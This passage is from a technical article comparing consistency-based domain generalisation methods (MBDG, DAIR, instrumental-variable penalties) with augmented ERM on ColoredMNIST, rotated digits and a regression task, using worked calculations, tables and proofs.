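The model switches from deciding by colour to deciding by shape at a multiplier of about 0.22, well before it meets the default limit. At the limit, it still uses colour a little, and its confidence varies by 14 percentage points. Augmented ERM with the same copies also decides by shape, but its average divergence is 0.095, nearly four times the limit.

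### What the duality theorem promises

Maximising over the multipliers after minimising over f is not always the same as doing it in the reverse order. The difference in the resulting values is called the duality gap. For non-convex problems, such as those involving neural networks, it can be large, and solving the Lagrangian problem may then say little about the constrained one. Robey and colleagues prove that here the difference is limited. With high probability,

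|P* − D*| ≤ Lγ + εk(1 + ‖λ*‖) + a term that shrinks like √(log N / N).

P* is the lowest risk in the exactly invariant problem, and D* is the value of the Lagrangian problem for a network with N training examples. The first term accounts for the margin. In the second term, ε measures how closely the network can approximate any predictor in a much wider class, k is a constant, and ‖λ*‖ is the size of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter limit. The third term comes from the finite sample. The proof works because the problem is convex and has no duality gap over the wider class, and because a flexible network can closely approximate any predictor in that class.

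The theorem requires the loss and the divergence to be convex and bounded, and not to change too abruptly. At least one predictor must have a divergence strictly below the limit. The network family must also have finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings it can produce. The KL divergence is bounded only if the predicted probabilities stay above some positive minimum, so an implementation would have to enforce one for the theorem to apply.

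The theory also has two conditions that are harder to meet. It requires the true G, and it requires samples of the underlying images, which Robey and colleagues acknowledge are never available in practice. The result also compares the values of two optimisation problems, so it does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain. The Lagrangian problem constrains the network only on the training domains, so a network could satisfy every constraint and still perform poorly on images with a stain that no training hospital uses.

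### The training algorithm

MBDG alternates between improving the network and adjusting the multiplier. One iteration has six steps:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images from the pooled training domains.
2. Generate an altered copy of each image with the learned G.
3. Compute the network's predictions for each image and its copy, and average the KL divergence between them over the batch.
4. Compute the average classification loss on the original images.
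5. Change the network's weights by one gradient step that reduces loss + λ × divergence.
6. Replace λ with λ + η × (divergence − γ), or with zero if the result is negative. Here η is the step size for the multiplier.

The last step raises λ while the divergence exceeds the margin and lowers it otherwise. The classification loss uses only the original images, so the copies affect the network only through the divergence. The classification loss is still needed, because a network that gave every image the same prediction would have zero divergence.

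This procedure is simpler than the one in the theory. Robey and colleagues prove that alternating updates approach a solution provided that each network update nearly minimises the whole Lagrangian, but the practical algorithm takes a single gradient step per update. It also uses one multiplier for all the domains instead of one for each, and compares two observed versions of an image because the underlying image is unavailable. If the network is exactly invariant, replacing the underlying image with a second observed version makes no difference, because both versions must receive the same prediction as the underlying image. With a positive margin, the results can differ somewhat.

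The default step size for the multiplier λ is 0.05. For a model with the divergence in the first row of the table above, λ would rise by 0.05 × (0.479 − 0.025), or about 0.023, at each iteration. About ten such iterations would bring it to 0.22, the value at which the ideal model starts to follow shape.

The multiplier also depends on the test domain. Robey and colleagues found that on ColoredMNIST it decayed to zero when the test domain was +90% or +80%, because the network met the limit on divergence early in training. When the test domain was −90%, the network at first exceeded the limit, so the multiplier rose and gradually pushed the divergence down to it.

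The two-bit arithmetic predicts this pattern. The ideal ERM model's average divergence on randomly recoloured copies is only 0.008 with the +90% domain held out, and zero with the +80% domain held out. Ordinary training already satisfies the constraint in both cases, so the constraint matters only for the standard training pair.

### Learning the transformation with MUNIT

To produce the altered copies that MBDG needs before the classifier can be trained, Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, a neural network that translates images from one collection into the style of another and can produce many different results from one image. MUNIT consists of two autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images, and two generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

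MUNIT makes a copy in three stages. An encoder splits the image into a content code, which should describe the underlying image, and a style code, which should describe the domain. The program then replaces the style code with one drawn at random from a normal distribution. Finally, a decoder produces the copy from the original content code and the new style code. For a coloured digit, the content should be the shape and the style should include the colour. In an example from Robey and colleagues, MUNIT turns a red 5 into a green one.

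Engineers normally train MUNIT on two separate collections, such as summer and winter photographs. Robey and colleagues use the same pooled training images as both collections. The pool contains several domains, so the network encounters their different styles while learning to map the pool to itself. The training procedure requires varied outputs for the same image, which prevents the network from simply reproducing each input. This stage requires no class or domain labels.

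This is an advantage over the recolouring discussed earlier, which required the engineer to know in advance that colour was the spurious feature. However, MUNIT has no information about which features are spurious. It separates what tends to stay fixed in its translations from what varies, and the method works only if the fixed features are the ones relevant to the label and the varying features are not. If the translator treated the thickness or curvature of a stroke as style and changed it too much, it could turn one digit into another, and the classifier would then learn to ignore a feature that distinguishes the two digits.

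The translator is also limited to the variation in its training data. Robey and colleagues say it cannot be expected to capture the full range of differences in unseen domains. This limitation matters little on ColoredMNIST because both colours are common in the training domains.

How often the translator changes the colour matters more. A copy with the same colour as the original adds nothing to the divergence in the two-bit model, so a translator that rarely changes colour makes the limit easier to meet. If only 5% of the copies changed colour, the ideal model could stay within the default margin of 0.025 and still follow colour whenever it conflicted with shape. It would score 10% on the −90% domain. A small measured divergence is therefore evidence of invariance to a feature only if the copies vary that feature.

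When the relevant change is known, an engineer can replace MUNIT with ordinary image processing without changing the rest of the algorithm. Robey and colleagues tried this on tissue slides, using changes in brightness and contrast, colour jitter, and three sets of randomly chosen alterations. All five worked well within MBDG, but the learned transformation gave the best accuracy.

### Why coloured digits break the theory

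ColoredMNIST violates the assumption that label probabilities stay the same across domains. Robey and colleagues state this in a footnote, and Robey (2024) repeats it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The assumption fails because colour depends on the recorded label, whereas a stain depends only on the hospital.

A grey 3 has label 1 with probability 25% in every domain, but the probability for a red 3 varies across domains. The theory requires the two probabilities to be equal, and no transformation that only adds colour could make them so.

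Part of the argument still holds, because a predictor that ignores colour has the same risk in every domain, so the maximum over domains still drops out for such predictors. But the claim that invariance does not worsen performance is false, since a model that uses colour can do better in the +90% domain. Invariance is still the right choice for the worst case, but this follows from the particular design of ColoredMNIST. The duality theorem cannot explain MBDG's success on the benchmark, which has to be judged by experiment.

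### Comparing losses instead of predictions

MBDG compares two predictions without using the label. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, propose comparing the two losses instead. Their method is called DAIR, for data augmented loss invariant regularization. If a is the loss on the original and b is the loss on the copy, DAIR minimises the average of

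½a + ½b + λ(√a − √b)².

The first two terms are the objective of augmented ERM, so DAIR learns from the labels of the copies as well as those of the originals. The third term penalizes the difference, with a fixed weight λ. When there are two classes and the copy keeps its label, equal losses imply equal predictions. With more classes, the requirement is weaker, because the model must give the correct label the same probability for the image and its copy but can divide the rest differently among the wrong labels.

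Comparing losses also makes sense when the alteration changes the label. Huang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two zebras and the question of how many there are. If an editor removes one zebra, the correct answer becomes one. Forcing the two predictions to match would be a mistake, but it is still reasonable to train the model to answer equally well for both images.

The simplest penalty of this kind would be the absolute difference |a − b|. Huang and colleagues prove that this is never smaller than the squared difference of the square roots. If a is the larger loss, the exact gap between the two penalties is

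(a − b) − (√a − √b)² = 2√b(√a − √b).

The two penalties are equal when the losses are equal or the smaller one is zero. For losses of 1 and 0, both penalties are 1. For losses of 5 and 4, the absolute difference is still 1, but the square-root form gives only 0.056. Huang and colleagues argue that this improves training by letting the network learn the task first, while the losses are large and the penalty is weak. As the losses on the originals fall, the penalty becomes stronger and pushes the network towards consistency.

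Penalizing the absolute difference between the losses can also make the classifier worse. Suppose the copy's loss, b, is larger than the original's, a. The total is then (½ − λ)a + (½ + λ)b. If λ is greater than ½, the coefficient of a is negative, so the network can reduce the total by doing worse on the original, however small the gap between the losses is. The network can also easily remove the penalty by giving every class the same probability for every image, which makes all the losses equal and the classifier useless.

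With the square-root form, the incentive to do worse on the original appears only when √(b/a) exceeds 1 + 1/(2λ). At λ = 1, for example, the larger loss must be more than 2.25 times the smaller one. A very large λ reduces this advantage, because the ratio then needs to be only slightly above 1. The penalty also flattens out as the losses approach each other, whereas the gradient of the absolute difference changes sign abruptly where they are equal.

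Huang and colleagues saw this difference in a small test with only the digits 6 and 9. They trained on upright digits and on copies turned by 180 degrees, whose labels were switched, and tested on digits turned by 45 degrees. Only the square-root form beat ERM. With a large weight, the absolute difference produced a classifier no better than chance. A KL penalty on the predictions also did worse as its weight grew, which is expected when the correct labels of the two images differ.

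A larger λ makes the losses more consistent, and Huang and colleagues give a bound on how much. Any minimiser of the DAIR objective must do at least as well on it as a network that gives all K classes equal probability. That network has zero penalty and a loss of ln K on every image, so the average penalty at the minimum is at most (ln K)/λ. For two classes and λ = 100, this is about 0.007. They also prove, for logistic loss, a convergence bound that worsens in proportion to λ, so a very large weight may slow training. In their experiments, they tried several values of λ on validation data, and the best were between 0.2 and 100.

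The engineer must supply the alteration, since DAIR does not learn one, and record which copy belongs to which original. Processing both images takes about twice as much computation as processing one, but augmented ERM already requires most of that computation.

### Fixed and adjusted weights

DAIR uses a penalty whose weight stays fixed during training, while MBDG sets a limit and adjusts the weight to meet it. If MBDG's step size for the multiplier is zero, λ never changes and the constraint becomes a fixed penalty. In some problems, the right fixed weight also gives exactly the same answer as the constraint. In the two-bit example, a fixed weight of 1.46 and a limit of 0.025 lead to the same predictor because the loss and the divergence are both convex in the predicted probabilities.

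Nobody knows the right weight in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average close to 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier, 15 reached the target. The adjusted version was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

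For non-convex problems, a suitable fixed weight may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. A penalty with a fixed weight c instead minimises cos x + c sin x. This function curves downwards over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at an end, and no value of c leads to π/6. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit and cos x is needlessly high.

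The simplest way to adjust the weight, alternating plain gradient steps as MBDG does, also fails on this example because it does not settle on a solution. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes the weight respond to changes in the violation as well as its size. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested. Constraints on neural networks may need similar care because each small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the divergence. The extra computation was about 5% in one of their experiments and 2% in another.

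Robey and colleagues compared fixed and adjusted weights on ColoredMNIST and found that the divergence stayed well above the margin when the weight was fixed. In the two-bit calculation, the default weight of 1 gives a divergence of 0.044, which shows how this can happen. However, their fixed-weight version also differs from MBDG in another way, shown in the following table.

| Method | Labels used in the classification loss | What it compares | Weight of the comparison |
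|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented ERM | Originals and copies | Nothing | None |
| MBDG | Originals only | Predictions | Adjusted |
| MBDG with a fixed weight | Originals and copies | Predictions | Fixed |
| MBDG with augmentation | Originals and two copies of each | Predictions | Adjusted |
| DAIR | Originals and copies | Losses | Fixed |

A difference in results between MBDG and its fixed-weight version could therefore come from adjusting the weight, using the copies' labels, or both. Isolating the effect of the adjustment would require using the same classification loss in both versions.

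A constraint is easiest to justify when the limit is a real requirement, such as a phone's fixed memory, which makes any model that exceeds it unusable. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may be more suitable for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Prediction consistency on coloured digits seems closer to these cases, since nothing outside the experiment makes 0.025 the right margin. Robey and colleagues drew margins between 0.0001 and 0.01 in their random hyperparameter search, all below their own default. The margin still has to be tuned, but it is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it sets how much the predictions may differ on average. An engineer can measure this difference after training, including on new images, where a model that met the limit in training may exceed it.

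## How do the two compare when they use the same altered images?

A fair test of a consistency constraint would give both methods the same altered images, labels, network and tuning effort, and vary only the term that compares an image with its altered copy. The experiments on coloured digits meet these conditions to different degrees. Their results consistently show that such a term improves on augmented ERM when the original images stay in the training set, but conflict on whether a fixed penalty is enough.

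### Four uses of one learned recolouring model

Robey and colleagues compared four ways of training on ColoredMNIST with image copies made by the MUNIT translator: augmented ERM, MBDG, MBDG with a fixed weight (the fixed penalty in the table), and MBDG with augmentation. The ERM scores come from DomainBed's stored results, not from a new run.

| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average | Conflicts decided by shape (−90%) |
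|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Augmented ERM | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% | 19% |
| Fixed penalty | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% | 26% |
| Constraint and augmentation | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% | 59.0% | 36% |
| Constraint alone (MBDG) | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 82% |

The last column gives a rough estimate, based on the score on the −90% domain, of how much the model relies on shape rather than colour. Shape and colour point to different labels in 70% of the images in that domain. A model that always follows colour in these conflicts scores 10%, and one that always follows shape scores 75%. Ignoring misread digits, a model that follows shape in a share s of the conflicts has an accuracy of 10 + 65s per cent. By this measure, augmented ERM followed shape in about a fifth of the conflicts and MBDG in about four fifths.

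Most of MBDG's advantage over augmented ERM comes from the reversed domain (−90%), where it scored 41.0 points higher. It scored 17.7 points higher on +80% and 1.7 points higher on +90%. Its advantage over the fixed penalty comes entirely from the reversed domain, since the fixed penalty was 5.3 points better on +80% and the two were within half a point of each other on +90%. Without the reversed domain, the fixed penalty would have the highest average of any method, at 73.5%.

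On the −90% domain, every method except MBDG did worse than chance. Augmented ERM matched IRM, which had the highest score (23.1%) of the 14 DomainBed methods listed for comparison. ERM's scores of about 50% on the other two domains seem surprisingly low compared with the 72.7% and 73.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported, but Robey and colleagues chose hyperparameters by holding out each training domain in turn, which probably explains much of the difference.

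### What the ablation isolates

The fixed-penalty version fixes the weight on the divergence and also trains on the copies' labels. It adds the two classification losses instead of averaging them, so a weight of 1 on the divergence counts for about half as much as it would in MBDG. Because of these other differences, the 36-point gap on the −90% domain cannot be attributed to adjusting the weight.

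The version that combines the constraint with augmentation is a better test of the effect of the copies' labels, since it adjusts its weight as MBDG does. It scored 30 points lower than MBDG on the −90% domain. This is surprising, because if the translator recoloured the copies evenly, their labels should have led the model to rely more on shape. One possible cause is again the balance of the terms. This version adds up three classification losses, so the multiplier has to grow about three times as large to have the same effect, with the same default step size.

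Random variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the gaps. Robey and colleagues report uncertainties of at most 0.2 points for all four methods that use copies, compared with 10.7 points for IRM on the −90% domain. The uncertainties of 0.2 points or less are remarkably small for such an unstable benchmark, and they don't cover the choice of translator or the design of the loss.

The constraint also had more settings to tune. MBDG has a margin and a step size for the multiplier, while the fixed penalty has one weight and augmented ERM has no extra settings. However, the MBDG models in the published training curves used the default margin of 0.025, which is outside the range of the random search, so their margin was not a lucky result of that search.

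In the same curves, the divergence stayed above the margin when the weight was fixed. This fits the accuracy figures, but the captions differ on which fixed-weight run failed to reach the margin. The main caption refers to the −90% domain, while the fixed-weight panel's caption refers to +90%. The fixed penalty scored 73.3% on +90%, so if that run stayed above the margin, a model can violate the constraint and still generalise well.

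### Hand-coded recolouring and a fixed penalty

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test in which simple code recoloured the digits. Their design isolates the consistency term better, because setting the term's weight λ to zero gives exactly augmented ERM. Both methods learn from the same labels with the same balance between originals and copies. They tuned the other hyperparameters, such as the step size, for plain ERM and reused them for DAIR, tuning only λ.

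The DAIR experiments used two recolouring schemes. One painted each copy red or green with equal probability, and the other, called adversarial, switched a copy's colour with a stated probability of 0.1. Under both schemes, DAIR and a KL penalty on the predictions each reached about 72% accuracy on the reversed test set, while augmented ERM reached at most 50%. If colour agrees with the label in 10% of the test images, as in the standard benchmark, these accuracies imply that models trained with DAIR or the KL penalty followed shape in about 95% of the images where shape and colour pointed to different labels. Augmented ERM did so in at most 62%.

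The KL result also shows that success on coloured digits does not require adjusting the penalty weight during training. This changes how to read the ablation by Robey and colleagues, whose fixed-penalty version scored 27.2% with learned recolouring, compared with about 72% here. Apart from scaling, both use the same objective, which adds a fixed multiple of the KL divergence to the classification losses on originals and copies.

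Several differences could explain why the fixed penalty did so much better in one experiment than in the other. Robey and colleagues drew penalty weights between 0.5 and 10, which correspond to λ values of 0.25 to 5 in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues found that some of their tasks needed a much larger λ for the best results. The learned translator may also have changed colours less reliably than code does. Finally, Huang and colleagues plot test accuracy against λ, so their 72% may describe the best weights on the curve rather than a weight that someone without test labels would have chosen.

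Augmented ERM did much worse than expected from the two-bit arithmetic. Huang and colleagues describe training data in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Adding one uniformly recoloured copy of each image lowers the agreement to 70%, which is below the 75% threshold, so an ideal learner would follow shape and score 75%. The real network scored at least 25 points lower. Reducing the agreement to five points below the threshold was evidently not enough for a network that learns colour more easily than shape.

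If the adversarial scheme changes the colour of only a tenth of the copies, colour still agrees with the label in 86% of the pooled images, and the ideal augmented learner should follow colour and score 10%. Uniform recolouring should therefore work far better, yet Huang and colleagues report that augmented ERM did somewhat better with the adversarial scheme. Both the result and the name would make more sense if the copies kept their colour with probability 0.1 and switched it otherwise, since the pooled agreement would then be 54%. The consistency result depends less on this detail, because a heavy enough penalty discourages reliance on colour even if few copies change it.

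Augmentation can work on this benchmark without a consistency term. Ilse and colleagues reached 74.1% by training an ordinary classifier with random changes of hue and position. Huang and colleagues kept the unaltered originals as half of the training data, which preserved much of the original link between colour and label. Their experiment therefore shows the value of adding a consistency term to this particular mixture, but it does not compare the term with the best use of recoloured images.

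### Rotations that do or do not cover the test images

In the rotated-digit experiments, rotation is unrelated to the label, so a model fails because the images look unfamiliar, not because a correlation has reversed. Huang and colleagues tested on digits rotated by any angle from 0 to 360 degrees. They rotated the training copies by 0 to 30 degrees in one experiment and by the full range in another. They also replaced some training labels with random digits but left the test labels clean.

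With the narrow range, augmented ERM improved greatly on ERM, and both DAIR and the KL penalty improved on augmented ERM. DAIR held up better than the KL penalty as the label noise increased. With the full range, augmented ERM performed very well, and none of the consistency terms improved on it. Huang and colleagues suspect that consistency terms generally add nothing when well-designed augmentation has already made a model invariant to the changes it will meet at test time.

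The full range of rotations isn't an ideal test of consistency, though, because an inverted 6 can look like a 9. A model that gives every rotation of a 6 the same prediction will have trouble with some 9s. The augmented model also trains on similar-looking images labeled 6 and 9, but it isn't explicitly required to make the same prediction for a digit when it is upright and inverted.

In the narrow-range experiment, accuracy rose with the penalty weight λ, peaked and then fell, which Huang and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimisation. With other forms of consistency penalty, accuracy dropped to 10% at large weights, which is chance level for ten digits, and changing the step size did not help. Adding a badly chosen penalty to good augmentation can therefore make a model much worse.

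### A reversed feature in a regression task

Huang and colleagues also built a regression counterpart of ColoredMNIST, in which the model predicts the biological activity of chemical compounds from binary features. They added a spurious feature that was 1 when a compound's activity was above the training median and 0 otherwise, then reversed the rule at test time. In the altered copies, they set this feature to 0 or 1 at random. They kept λ at 10 and tried three loss functions: squared error, the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily, and a tilted loss, which gives less weight to examples with high losses. The table shows the root mean square error on the test set, with and without noise in the training targets. Lower values are better.

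| Loss function | Noise level | ERM | Augmented ERM | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0% | 1.97 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| Squared error | 40% | 5.30 | 3.47 | 2.99 |
| Huber | 0% | 1.84 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Huber | 40% | 4.40 | 2.18 | 1.70 |
| Tilted | 0% | 1.74 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Tilted | 40% | 2.01 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

On data without the spurious feature, ERM with squared error had an error of 1.23. In the noiseless case, augmentation alone removed 82% of the error that the feature added, and DAIR removed all of it. Augmented ERM did far better here than on ColoredMNIST, even though the spurious feature perfectly indicated whether each training target was in the upper or lower half.

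The benefit of the consistency term also depended on the loss function. At 40% noise, DAIR lowered the augmented model's error from 3.47 to 2.99 with squared-error loss, but only from 1.33 to 1.31 with the tilted loss. Switching from squared-error to tilted loss helped far more than adding the consistency term. Some of DAIR's benefit may therefore come from making the model less sensitive to corrupted targets, which a suitable loss function can do without comparing copies.

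### Penalising errors that vary with the alteration

Akbar and colleagues add a term based on instrumental variables rather than on comparing pairs of images. In statistics, an instrumental variable is a source of random variation that affects the input and influences the outcome only through that input. Altering images at random creates something similar, because the settings of the alteration, such as the shift in hue, are unrelated to the label. A good model's errors should therefore not vary with those settings.

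For ColoredMNIST, let g be the list of settings used for an altered image x′, and let h(x′) be the model's prediction. Apart from a rescaling of g, the method minimises

α × average loss on the altered images + ‖average of g × (y − h(x′))‖².

The second term grows if, for example, brighter copies push the model towards label 1, since the errors then depend on brightness. This requirement is weaker than consistency because opposite effects can cancel. If a hue shift raised the predictions for red digits and lowered those for green ones by the same amount, the term would not grow. The engineer has to record the settings but need not keep the original image beside its copy.

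Akbar and colleagues prove that, in their linear Gaussian model, this kind of objective is equivalent to training against the worst alteration within a range. The range includes alterations with up to 1 + 1/α times the squared size of those actually used, so with α = 1/3 it includes alterations twice as large. With unlimited data, the error in the estimated causal effect is never greater than with augmentation alone, and it is smaller whenever the alterations disturb a spurious direction. Similarly, consistency helped with the rotated digits when the training alterations were weaker than those in the test.

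In their simulations with 2,048 samples, the extra term brought no significant improvement when the alterations were either very small or very large. The best α was also intermediate, although the theory for unlimited data favours very small values.

On ColoredMNIST, small random changes to the images improved results substantially, and adding the new term improved them further. The version that chose α by cross-validation did best of all the methods tested, which all used the same network architecture. Akbar and colleagues trained on altered images instead of adding them to the originals, which may help explain why augmentation worked so much better for them than for Huang and colleagues.

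The ranking against other invariance methods deserves less weight. IRM and similar methods normally receive the +90% and +80% domains as separate groups. Akbar and colleagues instead formed groups by splitting the range of each alteration setting in two. This gives every method the same information, but it removes the difference in colour agreement between groups that IRM was designed to use.

The table compares the errors in Akbar and colleagues' experiment with the light sensor, on a scale where 0 corresponds to the true causal relation. The last column gives a range because they chose α in three ways.

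| Alteration | Augmentation alone | Augmentation with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.707 | 0.639 to 0.662 |
| Rotations and flips | 0.617 | 0.619 to 0.623 |
| Random rearrangement of pixels | 0.513 | 0.527 to 0.540 |
| All of these | 0.513 | 0.509 to 0.574 |

These figures do not support Akbar and colleagues' conclusion that the extra term dominates augmentation alone. The standard errors are about 0.08 to 0.09, so none of the differences is significant by the paper's own test. The extra term consistently lowered the error only with Gaussian noise, the least effective of the alterations. Using the instrumental term without the ordinary loss gave even higher errors, 0.955 for noise and 0.973 for rearranged pixels, compared with 0.827 for plain ERM. Many different predictors can satisfy the requirement, and without the ordinary loss little selects a good one.

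### Consistency without a change of domain

A consistency term can also help when the training and test images come from the same distribution. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of network with augmented ERM and with a consistency penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They changed nothing else about the model or data, and consistency training did better. Their penalty compares the network's internal representations of the original and altered images, taken just before the final layer, and like MBDG it uses only the labels of the originals. The experiment has no spurious feature that reverses, so it doesn't test how either method would perform on the −90% domain, but it suggests that part of the benefit of consistency is unrelated to reversed correlations.

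Yang and colleagues quantify this benefit for linear regression with N training examples, d input features and noise of variance σ². Suppose the alterations change the inputs along k directions that have no effect on the outcome. The expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is then

- with exact consistency: (d − k)σ² / N
- with augmented ERM: (d − k + m)σ² / N,

where m lies between 0 and k and depends on the alteration. Consistency removes the k irrelevant directions from the problem, whereas augmented ERM may still spend data on learning that they don't matter.

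A simulation with 30 features, 50 examples and noise of variance 1 closely matched the formula. When the alterations changed 20 irrelevant features, the error with consistency was 0.2, whatever the form of the alteration. The error of augmented ERM depended heavily on the form. It is also 0.2 if each copy reverses the sign of those features, which makes m zero, but the formula gives a little over 0.5 if each copy doubles them. Doubling the values leaves the direction of any chance correlation with the outcome unchanged, while reversing the sign cancels the correlation by pairing every value with its opposite under the same label, just as showing every digit once in each colour does on ColoredMNIST.

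## Why can a constraint succeed where augmentation with the same images fails?

A larger training set narrows the gap between augmented ERM and consistency training, but some of the gap can remain even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues prove this for a linear regression small enough to solve by hand. Its spurious input, like colour in ColoredMNIST, carries information about the label noise that the genuine features lack. The altered copies weaken the correlation between this input and the label but do not remove it.

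### A regression that augmentation does not solve

The target is y = x + ε, where x is a genuine input with variance σx² and ε is independent noise with variance σε², both Gaussian with mean zero. The model also receives a spurious input s, which equals y in training but is always 0 at test time. The model predicts w₁x + w₂s, so the best weights for the test are (1, 0), which leave an average squared error of σε².

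ERM chooses (0, 1), because repeating s gives the right answer for every training example. On the test data, this model always predicts 0. To discourage it, the altered copies keep x and y but replace s with ay + n, where a is a fixed number and n is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σn². Apart from a factor of ½, augmented ERM then minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²σx² + (w₂ − 1)²σε² + (w₁ + aw₂ − 1)²σx² + (aw₂ − 1)²σε² + w₂²σn².

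The first two terms come from the originals and the other three from the copies. The solution takes two steps:

1. Setting the slope in w₁ to zero gives w₁ = 1 − (1 + a)w₂/2.
2. Substituting this and setting the slope in w₂ to zero gives w₂ = 2(1 + a)σε² / [(1 − a)²σx² + 2(1 + a²)σε² + 2σn²].

In their simulation, Huang and colleagues set a to 0.5 and the variances of x, ε and n to 1, 0.25 and 0.1. The weight on s is then 0.75/1.075, or about 0.70, and the weight on x is about 0.48. The test error, σε² + (1 − w₁)²σx², is about 0.52, compared with an optimum of 0.25. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact averages. The model keeps some weight on s because s helps it predict ε, which x cannot do.

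With squared error as the loss, the square roots that DAIR compares are absolute errors, so its penalty is

λ × average of (|error on the original| − |error on the copy|)².

As λ grows without limit, the absolute errors must match on almost every pair. This can happen in two ways:

- The errors are equal. They differ by w₂[(1 − a)y − n], which varies from pair to pair, so w₂ must be 0.
- The errors are opposite. Then 2w₁x + [(1 + a)w₂ − 2]y + w₂n must always be 0. Since n is independent of x and y, w₂ must again be 0. That leaves w₁x = y, which is impossible because y contains ε.

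Only w₂ = 0 remains, and an ordinary regression of y on x then gives w₁ = 1. DAIR therefore recovers the optimal weights from the same copies.

The proof requires some noise in the copies, a condition that Huang and colleagues do not state. Without noise, and with a = 0.5, the weights (0, 4/3) make the prediction a third too large on every original and a third too small on every copy. The two losses are equal, and their average is 0.14, lower than the 0.25 of the correct weights. Training with DAIR would lead to these weights and do as badly on the test as ERM. A penalty on the difference between the two predictions would rule these weights out.

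The table applies the formulas to other copies. The last column adds a harder test, in which the spurious input reverses, so s = −y. A model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1.25 on either test.

| Method | Copies | Weight on x | Weight on s | Error if s is absent | Error if s reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Augmented ERM | a = 0.5, noise variance 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.21 |
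| Training on copies alone | a = 0.5, noise variance 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 2.11 |
| Augmented ERM | a = 0, noise variance 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Augmented ERM | a = 0.5, noise variance 10 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Augmented ERM | a = −1, noise variance 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DAIR, unlimited λ | a = 0.5, noise variance 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Augmented ERM can therefore reach the optimum if the copies are different enough. The noise variance σn² appears only in the denominator of w₂, so w₂ approaches 0 and w₁ approaches 1 as the noise grows. Copies with a = −1 reverse the spurious input and also remove its weight, which corresponds to showing every digit once in each colour. In the row with a = 0, s carries no information about y in the copies but still does in the originals, so some weight on s remains.

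A consistency penalty has the same effect as stronger noise, and the equivalence is exact when the penalty is λ times the average squared difference between the predictions for an original and its copy. If K is the average squared change in s between the two, the penalty adds λKw₂² to the objective, as does extra noise of variance 2λK in the copies. In the simulation, K is 0.41, so setting λ to 10 gives the same model as raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 8.35. The instrumental-variable term of Akbar and colleagues also acts like a stronger alteration. This is useful for images because actually altering them very strongly may damage the features that determine the label.

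Ordinary regularisation is not a substitute for the constraint. Huang and colleagues show that weight decay, which penalises all large weights, does not lead augmented ERM to (1, 0). In the simulated example, even the best strength of weight decay lowers the test error only from 0.524 to 0.506, because it shrinks the weights on both x and s.

They also extend the result to any number of genuine and spurious inputs, provided the copies add noise to every spurious input. If a second spurious input also equalled y and the copies left it unchanged, a model could satisfy the constraint perfectly while relying entirely on that input.

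### Averages and pairs

Augmented ERM likewise depends on how often colour agrees with the label in the enlarged training pool, whereas an exact consistency constraint depends only on whether colour ever changes between an image and its copy.

Suppose each copy switches between red and green with probability r. A divergence is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero on almost every pair. If r is above zero, some pairs contain a red 3 and a green 3, and the model must give both the same prediction. The ideal constrained model therefore ignores colour, even if only one copy in a thousand changes. By contrast, the ideal augmented model follows shape only when r exceeds about 0.29.

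A constraint can work even when the copies strengthen the misleading correlation. Huang and colleagues describe their adversarial scheme differently in an appendix than in the main text. In the appendix version, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the training images, and they redraw each copy's colour so that it agrees in 90% of the copies. Pooling the two raises the agreement to 85%, so the ideal augmented model predicts from colour and scores 10% on the reversed test set. However, the colour differs between image and copy in 26% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), which is enough for an exact constraint to stop the model from using colour.

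The measured accuracies were 72.6% for DAIR and 40.9% for augmented ERM. DAIR's score is close to the prediction, but the augmented network did much better than the ideal learner. It also did better than plain ERM, which scored 32.7%, although the copies made colour a better guide to the recorded label. The augmented network may have done so by memorising digits. The program kept recolouring the copies during training, so a network could fit the noisy labels by recognising individual digits, whose labels stayed the same while their colours varied.

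### How a margin weakens the constraint

Robey and colleagues explain the success of MBDG using the example of a red 5 that their translator turns green. They argue that the constraint forces the classifier to give both versions the same label, and so eliminates colour as a predictive feature. This is strictly true only if the margin is zero. With the default margin, as shown earlier, a model can still rely on colour if only 5% of the copies change colour.

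More generally, only the changed pairs contribute to the divergence in the two-bit model. If they make up a share r of all pairs, a limit of γ on the overall average allows an average divergence of

γ / r

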